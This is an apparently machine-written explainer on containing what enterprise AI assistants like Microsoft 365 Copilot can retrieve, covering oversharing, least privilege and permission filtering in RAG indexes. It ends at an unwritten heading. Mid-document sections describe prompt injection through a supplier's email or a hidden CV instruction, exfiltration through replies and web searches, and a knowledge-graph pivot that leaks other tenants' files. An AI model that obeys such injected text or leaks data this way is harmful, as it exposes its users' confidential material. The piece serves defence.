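# Limiting what enterprise AI assistants can read

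## What does an enterprise AI assistant read, and why does that need containing?

An enterprise AI assistant is a language-model product that searches an organisation's data and answers questions or carries out tasks for an employee. One example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The text that trains a language model does not include a particular firm's contracts or last week's mail, so when an employee asks a question, the product finds relevant material and passes it to the model with the question. Microsoft calls this step grounding.

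An assistant's usefulness and the harm it can do both depend on its read scope, meaning the set of documents, messages and calendar entries it can retrieve for a given request. Anything the assistant retrieves can appear in what it writes, and sometimes people other than the person who asked read the result.

### From the question to the answer

Suppose a purchasing manager types "prepare me for Thursday's meeting with the supplier". Microsoft's *Prepare for your meeting with Copilot* describes a feature that does nearly this. Copilot starts from the calendar entry and summarises related documents, tasks and earlier conversations. The employee can then ask further questions in a chat.

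Before any search, the software has to determine whose access rights apply. Each file or site has an access list, a record of who may open it. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on computer security, call the entries on such a list "principals", the units to which a system grants authority. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper by Microsoft researchers on access control for assistants, note that an entry can be a whole distribution list or security group rather than one person. The purchasing manager may therefore be allowed to open a folder only because of a mailing group they joined years ago.

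A program can use these rights in two ways. Under delegated access, it acts for a signed-in user and can never reach more than that user can. Under app-only access, it acts as itself, with no user present. Microsoft gives developers the example of a permission called Files.Read.All. The delegated form lets an application read only the files its user can open, while the app-only form lets it read every file in the organisation. Copilot follows the delegated pattern. Microsoft states that it reaches only data the signed-in user has permission to access, and that the organisation's sign-in rules, such as multifactor authentication, still apply. Permission inheritance is the rule that an assistant may read whatever its user may read.

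The search runs through Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to reach data in Microsoft 365. Microsoft lists emails, files, chats, meetings, people and projects among the sources, as well as the web and anything the employee attaches. A single switch, Work IQ, turns access to all the work data on or off. It is on by default for employees with the add-on licence.

Retrieval is the step that picks relevant passages out of all this. Bhatt and colleagues describe the usual method for a mailbox. The system converts every subject line, message body and attachment into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors. It converts the request the same way and picks the items whose vectors are nearest. If R(u) is the set of items that user u may open, and q is the request, retrieval returns the k members of R(u) most similar to q. R(u) can cover many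 years of mail and files, while k is small.

The assistant selects items from R(u) by similarity alone. For the purchasing manager, the nearest items might be the contract, the supplier's latest email, a chat about late deliveries and a memo about replacing the supplier next year. All four are relevant to Thursday's meeting. The similarity calculation does not take into account that the supplier should not see the memo, or that someone outside the company wrote the email.

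The system adds the passages to the manager's question and sends the combined text, called the context, to the model. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model has no inherent division between data and instructions. The model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. A sentence in the supplier's email can therefore affect the output in the same way as a sentence from the manager.

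That makes prompt injection possible. A prompt injection is text in a message, file or link that the model treats as an instruction although its user did not write it. David C's example is a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, which a recruiter's screening system then follows. The applicant can do this without access to the system. Some researchers use the name "indirect prompt injection" only for cases like this, where the text arrives through material that the system processes. *LocalAlign* (2026), a paper on defences, uses the shorter name "prompt injection" and treats all incoming mail to an email assistant as untrusted data.

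The model then writes the briefing, and Copilot shows it to the manager. Microsoft warns that other participants in the same meeting may see a different summary, because Copilot draws on what each person is allowed to open. Copilot also stores the exchange in the manager's chat history.

The request may end there, or it may lead to an action, such as sending the supplier an agenda. Bhatt and colleagues distinguish assistants that draft a message for the user to check from "fully agentic" ones that send it themselves. Sending mail is one exit path, a route by which data in the context can leave the organisation. Web search is a less obvious one. An older version of Microsoft's privacy page, from about 2024, gives the example of an employee who asks for a report on Fabrikam, a company the employee's firm may buy. Copilot sends the search engine Bing two short queries, "Fabrikam strategy" and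 "Fabrikam financials", without identifying the user or the firm. The target's name therefore leaves the firm, though the plan to buy it does not. Bing operates separately from Microsoft 365 and, Microsoft says, handles data under different terms.

### How data goes astray

Employees sometimes find material they should never have been able to open. Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1* describes a person who changes departments but keeps access to the old department's data, which Copilot can then use in new answers. The access check works as designed, but the access list is wrong. Access wider than the data's owner intended or the work requires is called oversharing. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026) lists access beyond the needs of a person's role first among the risks of leaving Copilot's data unsecured. The permission may have existed for years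 without consequence because the employee didn't know the file existed, but a search by meaning can find the file without anyone asking for it by name.

An answer can also reach someone with fewer access rights than the person who asked. Suppose the briefing draws on the memo about replacing the supplier, which the purchasing manager is allowed to read. If the manager forwards the briefing to a junior colleague or pastes a paragraph into the agenda, the information reaches people who couldn't open the memo, because the memo's access list doesn't apply to a paraphrase. This can happen even when every permission is correct and nobody has attacked the system.

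An outsider can also steer the assistant. Bhatt and colleagues consider an adversary who can send the victim email but can do nothing else. The adversary cannot open any of the organisation's files, but the assistant can open all of the victim's, and the adversary's text may be in the same context as those files. To obtain data, the adversary also needs an exit path to somewhere they can see, and a reply to their own email is enough.

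These cases need different remedies. Correcting the access lists fixes the problem of the employee who changed departments, but it doesn't help with the forwarded briefing, where the lists were already correct. It only partly protects against the outsider, because the assistant can find less for the attacker but can still reach everything the victim legitimately needs.

### Older statements of the problem

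Computer scientists faced the main elements of this problem on the shared machines of the 1960s and 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder open with the example of an airline, where a reservations agent may book and cancel for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for the flights in their charge. Both work for the same company, but they have different access because they have different jobs. The general principle, called least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder supported it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also pointed out that it leaves investigators fewer programs to check when something goes wrong.

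The wording covers programs as well as users, so it applies to an assistant. An assistant that inherits the manager's permissions has all the access the manager needs for their entire job, but it needs far less to prepare for one meeting. However, Saltzer and Schroeder considered their principles most useful as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs careful review but may still be acceptable.

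Restricting what a program can read does not restrict what it does with the material afterwards. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs a service, meaning a program that somebody else owns, and must give it confidential data for it to be useful. Even if the service can access only that data, it may pass the data to its owner. Preventing this is the confinement problem. Lampson noted that a customer can complain about wrong results if the service does its job badly, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

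Lampson's list of ways data could leak included files that another program could read later, the service's effect on the speed of the machine, and the bill. The service's owner has to receive a bill, and a dishonest service could encode the customer's data in the amount. Cutting the service off from every other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson judged this impractical. One of his alternatives was to let the customer determine what goes into channels such as the bill. An easier one was to accept some leakage and limit how much data could get out.

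An assistant's drafts and web queries are like Lampson's bill. The product can't be useful without them, but each can carry out part of the context. Lampson also required a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next. An assistant that stores chat history and remembers its user's preferences does not meet that condition. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) extends the question from fixed programs to AI agents that learn their behaviour.

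*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a precedent for the outsider's attack at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. A user gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the place to put debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing records.

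The user's own rights would not have allowed this. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given file. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with one token and the user's output with another, which would keep the two authorities separate.

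An assistant is a deputy of this kind, since it holds the manager's rights and can use them to follow instructions in the supplier's email. The parallel is not exact, because Hardy's compiler confused two authorities, whereas an assistant may hold only the employee's authority and confuse the sources of its instructions. David C thinks this is worse, because a programmer can repair a classical confused deputy but a language model is, in his words, "inherently confusable". He expects that nobody may ever fully cure prompt injection, and advises using safeguards outside the model to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

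### Where a limit can go

Once the contract, the email and the memo are in the same context, nothing inside the model reliably keeps them apart, so a firm limit has to restrict the model's input or output.

Retrieval is the earliest point at which to limit what an assistant reads. A limit there is the most secure kind, because a passage that never enters the context cannot leak from it, whoever asks the question or sees the answer. It is also the bluntest, because it has to apply before anyone knows what will happen to the answer. If it excludes the memo, the manager may go into Thursday's meeting badly prepared. Permission inheritance sets this limit at R(u), everything the manager may open. Least privilege would narrow it to a task scope, which covers only what one request or one kind of work needs.

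An organisation can also restrict what may enter the context together. The supplier's email can do little damage in a context that holds nothing confidential, and the memo is much safer in a context that holds no text from outsiders. Saltzer and Schroeder mention an early system, ADEPT, that gave each file the highest classification of any data used to create it. Under that rule, a single sentence from the memo would make the whole briefing as restricted as the memo, which is a good reason to keep the memo out of any briefing the manager means to share.

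The last place to control information is the output. Saltzer and Schroeder called control after release "putting strings on information". Their example was a tax adviser who may see a client's income but should not be able to pass it on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. Computer systems that could enforce such a rule were rare in 1975, and their mechanisms were incomplete. For the purchasing manager, a similar rule might let the assistant show the full briefing on screen but block it from emailing the text outside the company, or from searching the web while the memo is in the context. Controls on the output can at least take the recipient into account, but by then the model has rewritten what it read. Bhatt and colleagues find that filters that scan the output struggle when a sensitive fact appears in a disguised form, and that they don't check what the recipient has permission to see.

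Microsoft's own security advice is to trust AI only with "information you could afford to expose". Taken literally, that rules out the contract, the memo and probably much of the manager's mailbox. Yet Copilot's default setting for licensed users lets it search everything the manager can open.

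## Is it safe to let the assistant read whatever its user can read?

Microsoft argues that permission inheritance grants no new access. It tells administrators that Copilot surfaces only what the person asking may already view, so an employee who learns something from Copilot could have opened the same file without it. In the notation used earlier, R(u) does not change when the organisation buys the product.

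The rule also makes access easier to manage. According to Microsoft, Copilot uses the same access controls as the company's other services, and the index it searches applies the same limits for each user. An organisation therefore has only one set of access lists to maintain. If the assistant had its own, administrators would have to keep the two sets consistent, and every mismatch would either expose a file or hide one that somebody needed.

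The argument assumes, however, that the access lists are right. A list records the access people granted, whether by choice, by default or by accident. The argument also equates being able to open a file with knowing that the file exists, and Microsoft partly agrees with its critics on this point. In its guide for administrators, *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness*, the company accepts that Copilot makes existing access "far more visible and efficient" and calls oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying the product.

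### How access grows wider than anyone intended

Much of the trouble starts in SharePoint, where organisations using Microsoft 365 keep shared files on internal websites called sites. A file normally takes its access list from its folder, and the folder takes its list from the site. (SharePoint administrators also call this permission inheritance, but it differs from an assistant inheriting its user's rights.) An employee who saves a file to a site therefore shares it with everyone who can open the site. Microsoft observes that people do not always check who has access, and that some prefer to share with a large group rather than named individuals.

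A folder can also have its own access list. Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, an article for IT staff, gives the example of a folder inside a restricted library that is open to more people than the library itself. An administrator who checks only the library's access list will miss this.

Company-wide access is easy to grant. Microsoft explains that SharePoint has a built-in group, "Everyone except external users", which automatically includes every internal user. Once someone adds that group to a site, new recruits can open the site from their first day. Employees can also create links that work for anyone in the organisation, or for anyone at all without signing in. These links stay live for years if nobody sets an expiry date. Microsoft acknowledges that SharePoint's sharing settings default to the most permissive option, so an organisation has to change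 them to restrict sharing. In a post on Microsoft's blog, *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, Minasyan (2025) attributes most internal oversharing to this kind of configuration rather than to malicious users.

Job changes add to the excess access, as with the employee who moved departments and kept the old permissions. That employee still needs some of the old files, so the permissions stay "for a while", as Petri puts it. Then the help desk moves on to the next request and nobody goes back to remove them. There is more incentive to grant access than to remove it, because employees complain the same day if they have too little and have no reason to complain if they have too much.

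Syskit, a company that sells governance tools for Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 41% said their organisation left SharePoint sites open to all staff without restriction, and 35% said former employees' files remained available to current users. Although 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, only 4% could give an auditor a complete access report within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer.

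### Why the effort of searching mattered

Organisations lived with unmanaged permissions for years because stray files were hard to find. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, says that when Copilot launched, Microsoft's customers had unmanaged permissions, dead sites everywhere and security "through obscurity".

*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), an article for Fortune, cites Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, who also argues that enterprise permission systems were designed for human users, who give up when they meet enough friction, whereas agents "don't get frustrated or tired". The employee doesn't even have to be curious. In Petri's example, a finance analyst who has never looked for the payroll bonus file asks Copilot to summarise compensation trends, and the file turns up in the answer.

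An assistant can leave employees' permissions unchanged and still make them more likely to read documents they shouldn't. If N employees can open such a document and each has a probability p of coming across it in a given year, the expected number of improper readers that year is N × p. Suppose 5,000 employees can open the bonus spreadsheet. If one in 100,000 of them would find it by browsing, the expected number of readers is 0.05, so in practice nobody ever discovers the mistake. If one in 100 asks Copilot a question about pay that brings up the file, the expected number is 50. These figures are invented, but they show how Microsoft can be right that access, and therefore N, has not changed, while the organisation is much worse off because the assistant raises p.

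An assistant makes employees more likely to find sensitive files that they already have permission to open. Some commenters on Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* (2024) objected that employees could already find such files with SharePoint's search engine, and one pointed out that Copilot uses the search that the company has already opened to its staff. But a keyword search finds a file only if somebody decides to look and guesses a word in it. An attacker who takes over a single employee's account can also use the assistant to survey every document the account can reach, a risk that Microsoft itself lists.

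### The reported cases

The best-known cases come from an article that Business Insider published on 21 November 2024. According to the passages that Slashdot quotes, some customers deployed Copilot and then discovered that it let employees read an executive's inbox or sensitive HR documents. IT departments had chosen settings such as "allow all" for the HR software instead of selecting specific users. An unnamed Microsoft employee familiar with customer complaints said that an ordinary employee could suddenly see the chief executive's emails. This source had no obvious reason to make the product look bad, but Marc Benioff, who drew attention to the story, did, because he runs Salesforce, a competitor. There are no customer names and no count of cases in the quoted passages. The "allow all" setting would explain the access to HR documents but not to the inbox, since a mailbox has its own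 access rights.

Best of AI's *Microsoft's Copilot has an oversharing problem* (2024), a summary of the same article, adds that some corporate customers delayed deployment. Delays have since become common, judging by a survey in Palmer's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (2026), in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled deployment. Finnegan, writing for Computerworld, likewise reports that employees at some organisations obtained payroll data, confidential legal files and strategy documents through Copilot's answers, again without naming the organisations.

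Bargury told Fortune in December 2026 that Zenity had seen "many cases" in which agents revealed material information to employees who should not have had access to it. He was speaking of agents in general, not only of Copilot. Zenity sells software for policing AI agents and had raised $125 million in August, so it gains when companies worry about this. As John makes clear, the article was prompted by a comedy sketch that a technology adviser posted on TikTok, in which Copilot helps an employee called Brenda write her goals and mentions that her job ends in February. Microsoft had used a very similar hypothetical story two years earlier. *From Oversharing to Optimization* (alexpozin, 2024), another post on Microsoft's blog, asks readers to imagine typing a question about the organisation's structure and getting back details of a confidential reorganisation.

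Syskit's survey has the only count of incidents here, and the count is loose. Poireault reports that 39% of organisations had confirmed a security incident linked to misconfiguration or excessive access in Microsoft 365 in the past two years, and that 90% had confirmed or suspected one. Syskit did not ask whether an AI assistant was involved. The survey also found that 9% of organisations let an AI agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it, a practice that Microsoft's defence does not cover. If a colleague uses such an agent, it can show them files that only the deployer is allowed to open.

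Confidential material has probably reached the wrong employees through assistants at a fair number of organisations, since a Microsoft insider, journalists and security vendors all describe the same problem and the mechanism is simple. Nobody has shown how often this happens or how much harm has followed. Companies have little reason to publicise it, and employees who could already read the chief executive's mail before Copilot arrived, and did, had little reason to mention it.

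### Three million records

The most widely repeated number comes from Concentric AI, which sells software for finding and securing sensitive data. Its *Data Risk Report 2H 2025* (2026) states that the company's platform observed Copilot "accessing" an average of almost three million sensitive records per customer in the first half of 2025.

The wording refers to records that Copilot accessed, not all those it could have accessed. Concentric AI's product is built to observe this, since it logs employees' requests to Copilot and the data involved, according to the company's publicity. But the report never defines "accessed", and the literal meaning is hard to accept. Concentric AI counted a little over 3,000 user interactions with Copilot per organisation in the same period, so three million records would mean about a thousand sensitive records per interaction. Retrieval normally places a small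 number of passages in the context, so the figure probably covers more than the model read, perhaps every record that a search considered. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025) blurs the distinction further by using "has access to" in its headline and "accessed" in its text. It also ties the number to a figure of 55%, which comes from a separate finding in Concentric AI's report about files shared outside the organisation.

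The average is biased upwards and does not represent organisations in general, because Concentric AI excluded values below 1,000 on the assumption that those customers had already fixed the problem. It also removed outliers. All the data come from the company's own customers, in six industries. The company calls them a representative set but does not say how many there were.

Even an exact count of the sensitive records Copilot accesses would not measure oversharing, because some of that access is appropriate, such as when a payroll clerk asks about payroll. Concentric AI's figures on sharing are more directly relevant. On average, 57% of the records that organisations shared with their whole staff contained sensitive information. That figure also relies on the company's own software to identify sensitive information, and some of those records may be ones that everybody needs.

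### Repairing the access lists

Microsoft's clean-up procedure begins with finding the overshared sites. Administrators can run a report on the permissions of every site, which Microsoft recommends doing quarterly. They can also run monthly reports on where employees have recently created sharing links or shared with the whole company. Another assessment runs automatically each week, but Minasyan explains that by default it covers only the 100 most active sites. That leaves out an abandoned HR site from 2017, the sort of place where old mistakes survive, so administrators need the full report to find it.

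Administrators then have to rank the sites, because a large organisation may have thousands and cannot fix them all at once. Microsoft advises looking for overlapping warning signs, such as sensitive data on a site with links open to anyone, or a public site with no owner. Administrators also have to weigh the disruption of removing access, since some employees will be using access they were never meant to have. If a site cannot wait, they can immediately restrict it to a chosen group, overriding every earlier permission and link.

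Administrators need site owners for the rest. Microsoft's *Initiate site access reviews for Data access governance reports* gives two reasons: compliance rules keep IT administrators from seeing details of individual files, and owners are best placed to judge who needs what. The owner receives an email with a link to a page that lists the most exposed items first. The owner can then remove individuals or the "Everyone except external users" group, or delete links, before marking the review as complete.

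That page can count the same person more than once. A folder open to 40 people through a group, 10 by name and 20 through links shows up as 70 users (Microsoft's own example gives the sum as 80), even if some people have access in more than one of these ways. The administrator's report removes duplicates within groups, so it may show a different total for the same site.

Reviews are also slow. Administrators can start no more than 1,000 a month from the organisation-wide permissions report, so a company that wanted owners to check 12,000 sites this way would need a year. Each review stays pending until the owner acts. Microsoft lets administrators customise the email sent to owners, partly so that they do not mistake it for a suspicious message. The process does not cover OneDrive, where employees keep their own files, and it fails for sites that have no owner. In Syskit's survey, 47% of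 respondents named ownerless groups and sites as a key concern.

Administrators then change the settings that caused the problem. They can make new links open only for specific people by default, give links an expiry date, hide the company-wide group from the list of people to share with, and set a minimum number of owners for each site. Microsoft recommends rerunning its general assessment every 30 days.

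The repetition is necessary because oversharing comes from ordinary work. Employees create files, join groups and send links every day, and Microsoft warns that the old patterns recur as these accumulate. Stricter defaults slow this but don't stop it, because organisations have good reasons to share some things widely and a person in a hurry will sometimes pick the wrong audience. In its account of deploying Copilot internally, Microsoft says it uses automated checks to catch its own employees when they accidentally overshare sensitive data.

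### Bad permissions, or a protection that Copilot removed?

According to Petri, the fault lies entirely with the customer, because Copilot works as designed and exposes a failure of data management that IT departments had put off fixing. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, similarly called this a problem caused by AI systems "working exactly as advertised". A commenter on Slashdot compared complaints about Copilot to taking down the sign above a poisoned drinking fountain, since the water is still poisonous and anyone determined enough could always have found it.

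The other reading is that difficulty of access was itself a protection. It was a poor defence against a determined snoop, but it kept most employees from seeing most of what they should not, without anyone planning it or paying for it. A product that removes such a protection changes the risk, even if no policy mentioned it. In the arithmetic above, an organisation had been relying on a small p to make up for a large N, and Copilot raised p. The commenter's comparison fails here, because most people drink from a fountain only if they know it is there.

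Both readings are partly right. The first identifies the lasting repair, since an employee with improper access can still find the file by other means after the assistant is removed. But it understates Microsoft's responsibility. Microsoft makes both SharePoint and Copilot, and it chose the permissive defaults. According to Redmond, Copilot launched in March 2023, and Microsoft didn't release its blueprint for dealing with oversharing until late 2024. In early 2024 some of the clean-up tools still needed a separate licence, though Microsoft now includes them with Copilot.

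Which reading an organisation accepts affects what it does first. If bad permissions are the whole problem, it can deploy the assistant and clean up as it goes. Microsoft's blueprint allows this. It makes a pilot on low-risk sites optional, and Minasyan describes the main phase as expanding Copilot across the organisation while remediating the risks. If obscurity was protecting the files, the organisation needs a substitute before most employees get the assistant. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step in a Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), from a team that sells a handbook for administrators and not a clean-up product, recommends that order. It advises first giving licences to a few employees, because only real use can test the later steps, and then blocking Copilot from every site that might be confidential. These restrictions don't change employees' own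 access, and administrators can lift them for a site when a business need appears.

Restricting access before the wider rollout makes the assistant somewhat less useful in the early months and does not correct the underlying access lists. Restricting first is still safer, because it does not depend on a clean-up of permissions that most organisations have not done. In Syskit's survey, 76% had deployed or piloted an enterprise AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% said they had thoroughly reviewed permissions beforehand. For the others, permission inheritance means giving the assistant whatever the access lists allow without having thoroughly checked what that is.

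## How does a search index enforce permissions, and where does enforcement fail?

An access list protects a file only if the assistant's search applies it. The search works on short passages from files, stored in an index, which is a separate store built for fast searching. The software therefore has to copy each file's permissions into the index and check them there every time an employee asks a question.

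### How a file becomes passages

Researchers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 72 papers on RAG's privacy risks, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. During indexing, the software cleans the text of each file, splits it into passages and stores a vector for each passage in a database designed for similarity search. Retrieval then finds the k passages whose vectors are nearest to the question's. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), another survey, describes a further step in which a second model improves the order of the candidates before the system chooses the final k.

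Mu and colleagues explain that long passages blur the main idea and very short ones break up the meaning. Whatever the passage length, splitting documents multiplies the number of items that need permissions. In *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, Thornton (2026) split 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron into 152,064 passages of up to 300 tokens each. Every passage needs either its own access list or a reliable link to the list of the email it came from.

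In *Integrating Access Control with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Tackman and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype for patient records, which later papers call AC-RAG. It keeps permissions in a separate database that links each document's identifier to the users or roles that may read the document. In a follow-up, *Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering*, Chen and Taipalus (2026) put labels in the index itself. They labeled each of 16,412 medical questions and answers by type, such as symptoms or treatment, and specified which types each role, such as patient or doctor, could search.

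### Filtering before or after the search

AC-RAG filters after the similarity search. It finds the nearest passages, looks up their documents in the permissions database and discards passages the user may not read. This keeps forbidden text out of the model's context, but it may leave very few passages.

Suppose an employee may read 5% of the passages in an index, and the system retrieves the ten nearest passages, then filters out those the employee may not read. If relevance is unrelated to permission, each of the ten has a 5% chance of being readable, so 0.5 passages remain on average. The chance that none remain is 0.95 to the power 10, or about 60%, so most searches would leave the assistant with nothing, even if the index held thousands of passages that the employee could read. The system can compensate by fetching more passages. Fetching 200 would leave ten on average, but fewer than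 ten about 45% of the time. To be 95% sure of at least ten, it would have to fetch a little over 300.

Relevance and permission are rarely independent, though. Employees mostly ask about their own work and can usually open the files for it, so filtering after the search often does better than this. It does worse when somebody asks about a subject that other people handle. The ten passages nearest to a question about pay may all come from restricted HR files, while the pay policy that everyone can read ranks eleventh. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) proposes a measure of how filters and queries are related, because an average such as 5% does not capture this.

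If the system filters first, it searches only permitted passages, and the employee in the example gets ten of them. Microsoft recommends this order as the default in Azure AI Search, a service developers use to build search tools. Its documentation rates the recall (the share of correct results that the search finds) as very high. The strictest setting for filtering after the search has the lowest recall and can return nothing.

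Filtering first slows the search. Comparing a question with every vector in a large index takes too long, so databases usually use an approximate search. In a common method, HNSW, each vector is linked to some of its near neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the question. If the filter rules out 95% of the vectors, the search has to pass through many that it cannot return. Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search* warns that this increases processor load and delay.

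Filtering first can also miss results, because in these systems it often means filtering while the approximate search is running. AWS's *How metadata filter selectivity affects recall in Amazon S3 Vectors* reports that very selective filters made results worse in its measurements, and attributes this to approximate search in general. The effect also depends on the database software. In the tests in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, Milvus kept its recall stable by combining approximate and exact search, while pgvector frequently chose an approximate search when an exact one would have found everything in about the same time. Microsoft's documentation lists "no risk" of missed matches for filtering first, which is too strong as a general rule, though it also advises developers to consider an exhaustive search when very few passages match the filter.

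These misses make the assistant less useful but don't expose anything, and the employee can't tell that a better passage existed.

An organisation can avoid filtering by building a separate index for each role. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) calls an index "pure" for a role if the role may read everything in it, so results from a pure index need no permission check. However, the database must store a copy of each vector for every role that can read it. In the paper's example of 10,000 vectors and three roles, this takes 1.5 times the space of a single shared index. The multiplier is the average number of roles per passage, so it can grow quickly. For example, a staff handbook open to 200 roles would need 200 copies.

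*Don't Stir the Pot!* also considers mixed designs, which duplicate some blocks of vectors and filter the rest. *HONEYBEE* (2025) likewise partitions the database by role. These designs suit an organisation with a modest number of stable roles. They suit SharePoint less well, because any employee can share a file with three named colleagues, creating a combination of readers that matches no role.

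### Permissions that get lost or go out of date

Researchers have done little work on enforcing permissions in these systems. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 studies and classes 19 of them as defences based on access control, privacy or confidentiality. It describes only two of the 19, AC-RAG and Thornton's work, as enforcing users' permissions. Most of the others use techniques such as encryption or added noise. Chen and colleagues tested AC-RAG on 40 patient profiles generated by GPT-4, with two levels of access, and reported that it respected the permissions. They acknowledge that the sample was small and the access model simple. Some of the failures below are therefore inferred from how the systems work, and nobody has measured how common they are.

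Enforcement can first fail when software splits a file into passages. The file's access list is not part of its text, so the software that extracts the text must separately copy the list, or the document's identifier, to every passage. A developer who forgets this may not notice, especially when testing with an administrator's account that can open everything.

If a passage has no permissions attached, whether users can see it depends on the filter's default. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems grant access only on explicit permission. A filter that follows this rule hides the passage, and someone who needs it will eventually complain. A filter that only removes passages marked "restricted" lets it through, and the error will probably go unreported.

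Thornton tested a related error by randomly changing the sensitivity labels on up to 5% of items, and found no leaks. But the test did not change the labels showing which organisation or department owned each item, and most of the filtering relied on those. The result is therefore weak evidence that passages would stay protected after losing their access lists altogether.

Permissions stored in an index can also become outdated. Suppose a project group can read 40,000 passages and one member leaves. If the index stores each reader's name, the software has to update all 40,000 passages, and the former member can still find some of them until it finishes. If the index stores only the group's name, updating the membership list is enough, provided the system checks that list for each request. *HONEYBEE* describes how databases such as PostgreSQL can do this with row-level security, which determines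 the user's roles and their permissions when the user tries to read a row.

AC-RAG has an advantage here because a change in its permissions database can take effect at the next question without updating the vectors. A system can also combine the approaches by filtering with the permissions in the index, then checking the ten or so remaining passages against the current access lists. The second check adds little work and blocks people who have lost access. It doesn't help people who have just gained access, because the first filter has already removed the passages they can now read, but this only hides those passages until the index is updated. The delay is harder to control when another company holds the index.

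### One document, several audiences

An access list that covers a whole file cannot restrict some readers to part of it. For example, all managers may be allowed to read a board paper, except for an appendix on redundancies that only HR should read. People handle this by sending out a version without the appendix. If someone saves the full version where all managers can open it, every passage from the appendix inherits the managers' access.

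Passage-level access lists could solve this in principle. Chen and Taipalus could label every passage because their data consisted of self-contained questions and answers that already had types. Ordinary documents have no such structure, and nobody has recorded who may read each paragraph. Splitting documents into passages can also mix restricted and unrestricted text. Thornton's passages overlap by 50 tokens, a common way to avoid cutting an idea in half. If a restricted section begins in the middle of a passage, that passage contains material for both audiences, and a filter can only keep or remove all of it.

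Telling a model to withhold the restricted part of a mixed passage is a weak safeguard, because other text in the context can override the instruction. According to *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026), a few existing designs rely on such instructions, and most overlook the risk of exposing restricted information to the model at all. SD-RAG instead cleans the retrieved text before the model writes the answer, which keeps restricted words from that model as long as the system identifies them correctly.

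### Knowledge graphs that lead past the filter

Some systems add a knowledge graph to the similarity search, a network that links passages to the people, companies, projects and other things they mention. After the similarity search, the system looks up the names from the retrieved passages in the graph and follows their links to collect related material. This helps with questions whose answers are spread over several documents.

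Thornton shows how this can bypass a filter that works properly. An engineer asks about a computer system, and the filtered search returns engineering documents that mention a supplier called CloudCorp and that the engineer is allowed to read. The graph links CloudCorp to every other passage that mentions it, including another organisation's confidential incident reports. Those reports are two steps from a permitted document, and if the system checks permissions only in the similarity search, it can add them to the context.

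To measure this, Thornton generated 1,000 documents for four "tenants", meaning separate organisations or departments that share one system. For 334 of 350 ordinary questions, the search brought at least one forbidden item into the context, and on average 16 of about 110 items were forbidden. The filtered similarity search alone let in none. Many of the links came from employees, compliance standards and computer systems shared by several tenants, but in 52% of the leaking searches the path ran through something else, such as a date or a sum of money. Two unrelated documents can be neighbours in the graph because they mention the same date.

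The rates were lower on real text, with leaks for 139 of 200 queries on the Enron emails and 17 of 200 on company filings to the American securities regulator. These figures don't estimate how often a real organisation would suffer a harmful leak. Thornton invented the permissions, using Enron's departments and a keyword search for sensitive terms. The count also treats any passage from another department as forbidden, even one labelled public, as 92% of the Enron emails were. The paper describes half of the Enron queries as adversarial in one place and all of them as ordinary in another. The experiments do show that data can leak by this route and that ordinary questions can cause it.

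Checking permissions again after the system has followed the links reduced the leaks to zero in all three collections and added less than a millisecond. This is expected, because the check applies the same rule that Thornton uses to count leaks. The check also removed useful material. In the generated collection, the average number of permitted items per question fell from 94 to 56. Names such as CloudCorp belong to no single tenant, so the check removed all of them, including those that led only to permitted documents. Thornton suggests recording which tenants mention each name and checking permissions only on the passages, but did not test this.

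A graph of names and relationships can be sensitive even without the source passages. For example, a link between a company's finance director and a takeover target could be enough to reveal a confidential deal. Liu, Zhang and Wang found in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that systems with graphs may leak less raw text than ordinary retrieval but are much more vulnerable to attacks that extract names and relationships.

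### Refusals that reveal a document exists

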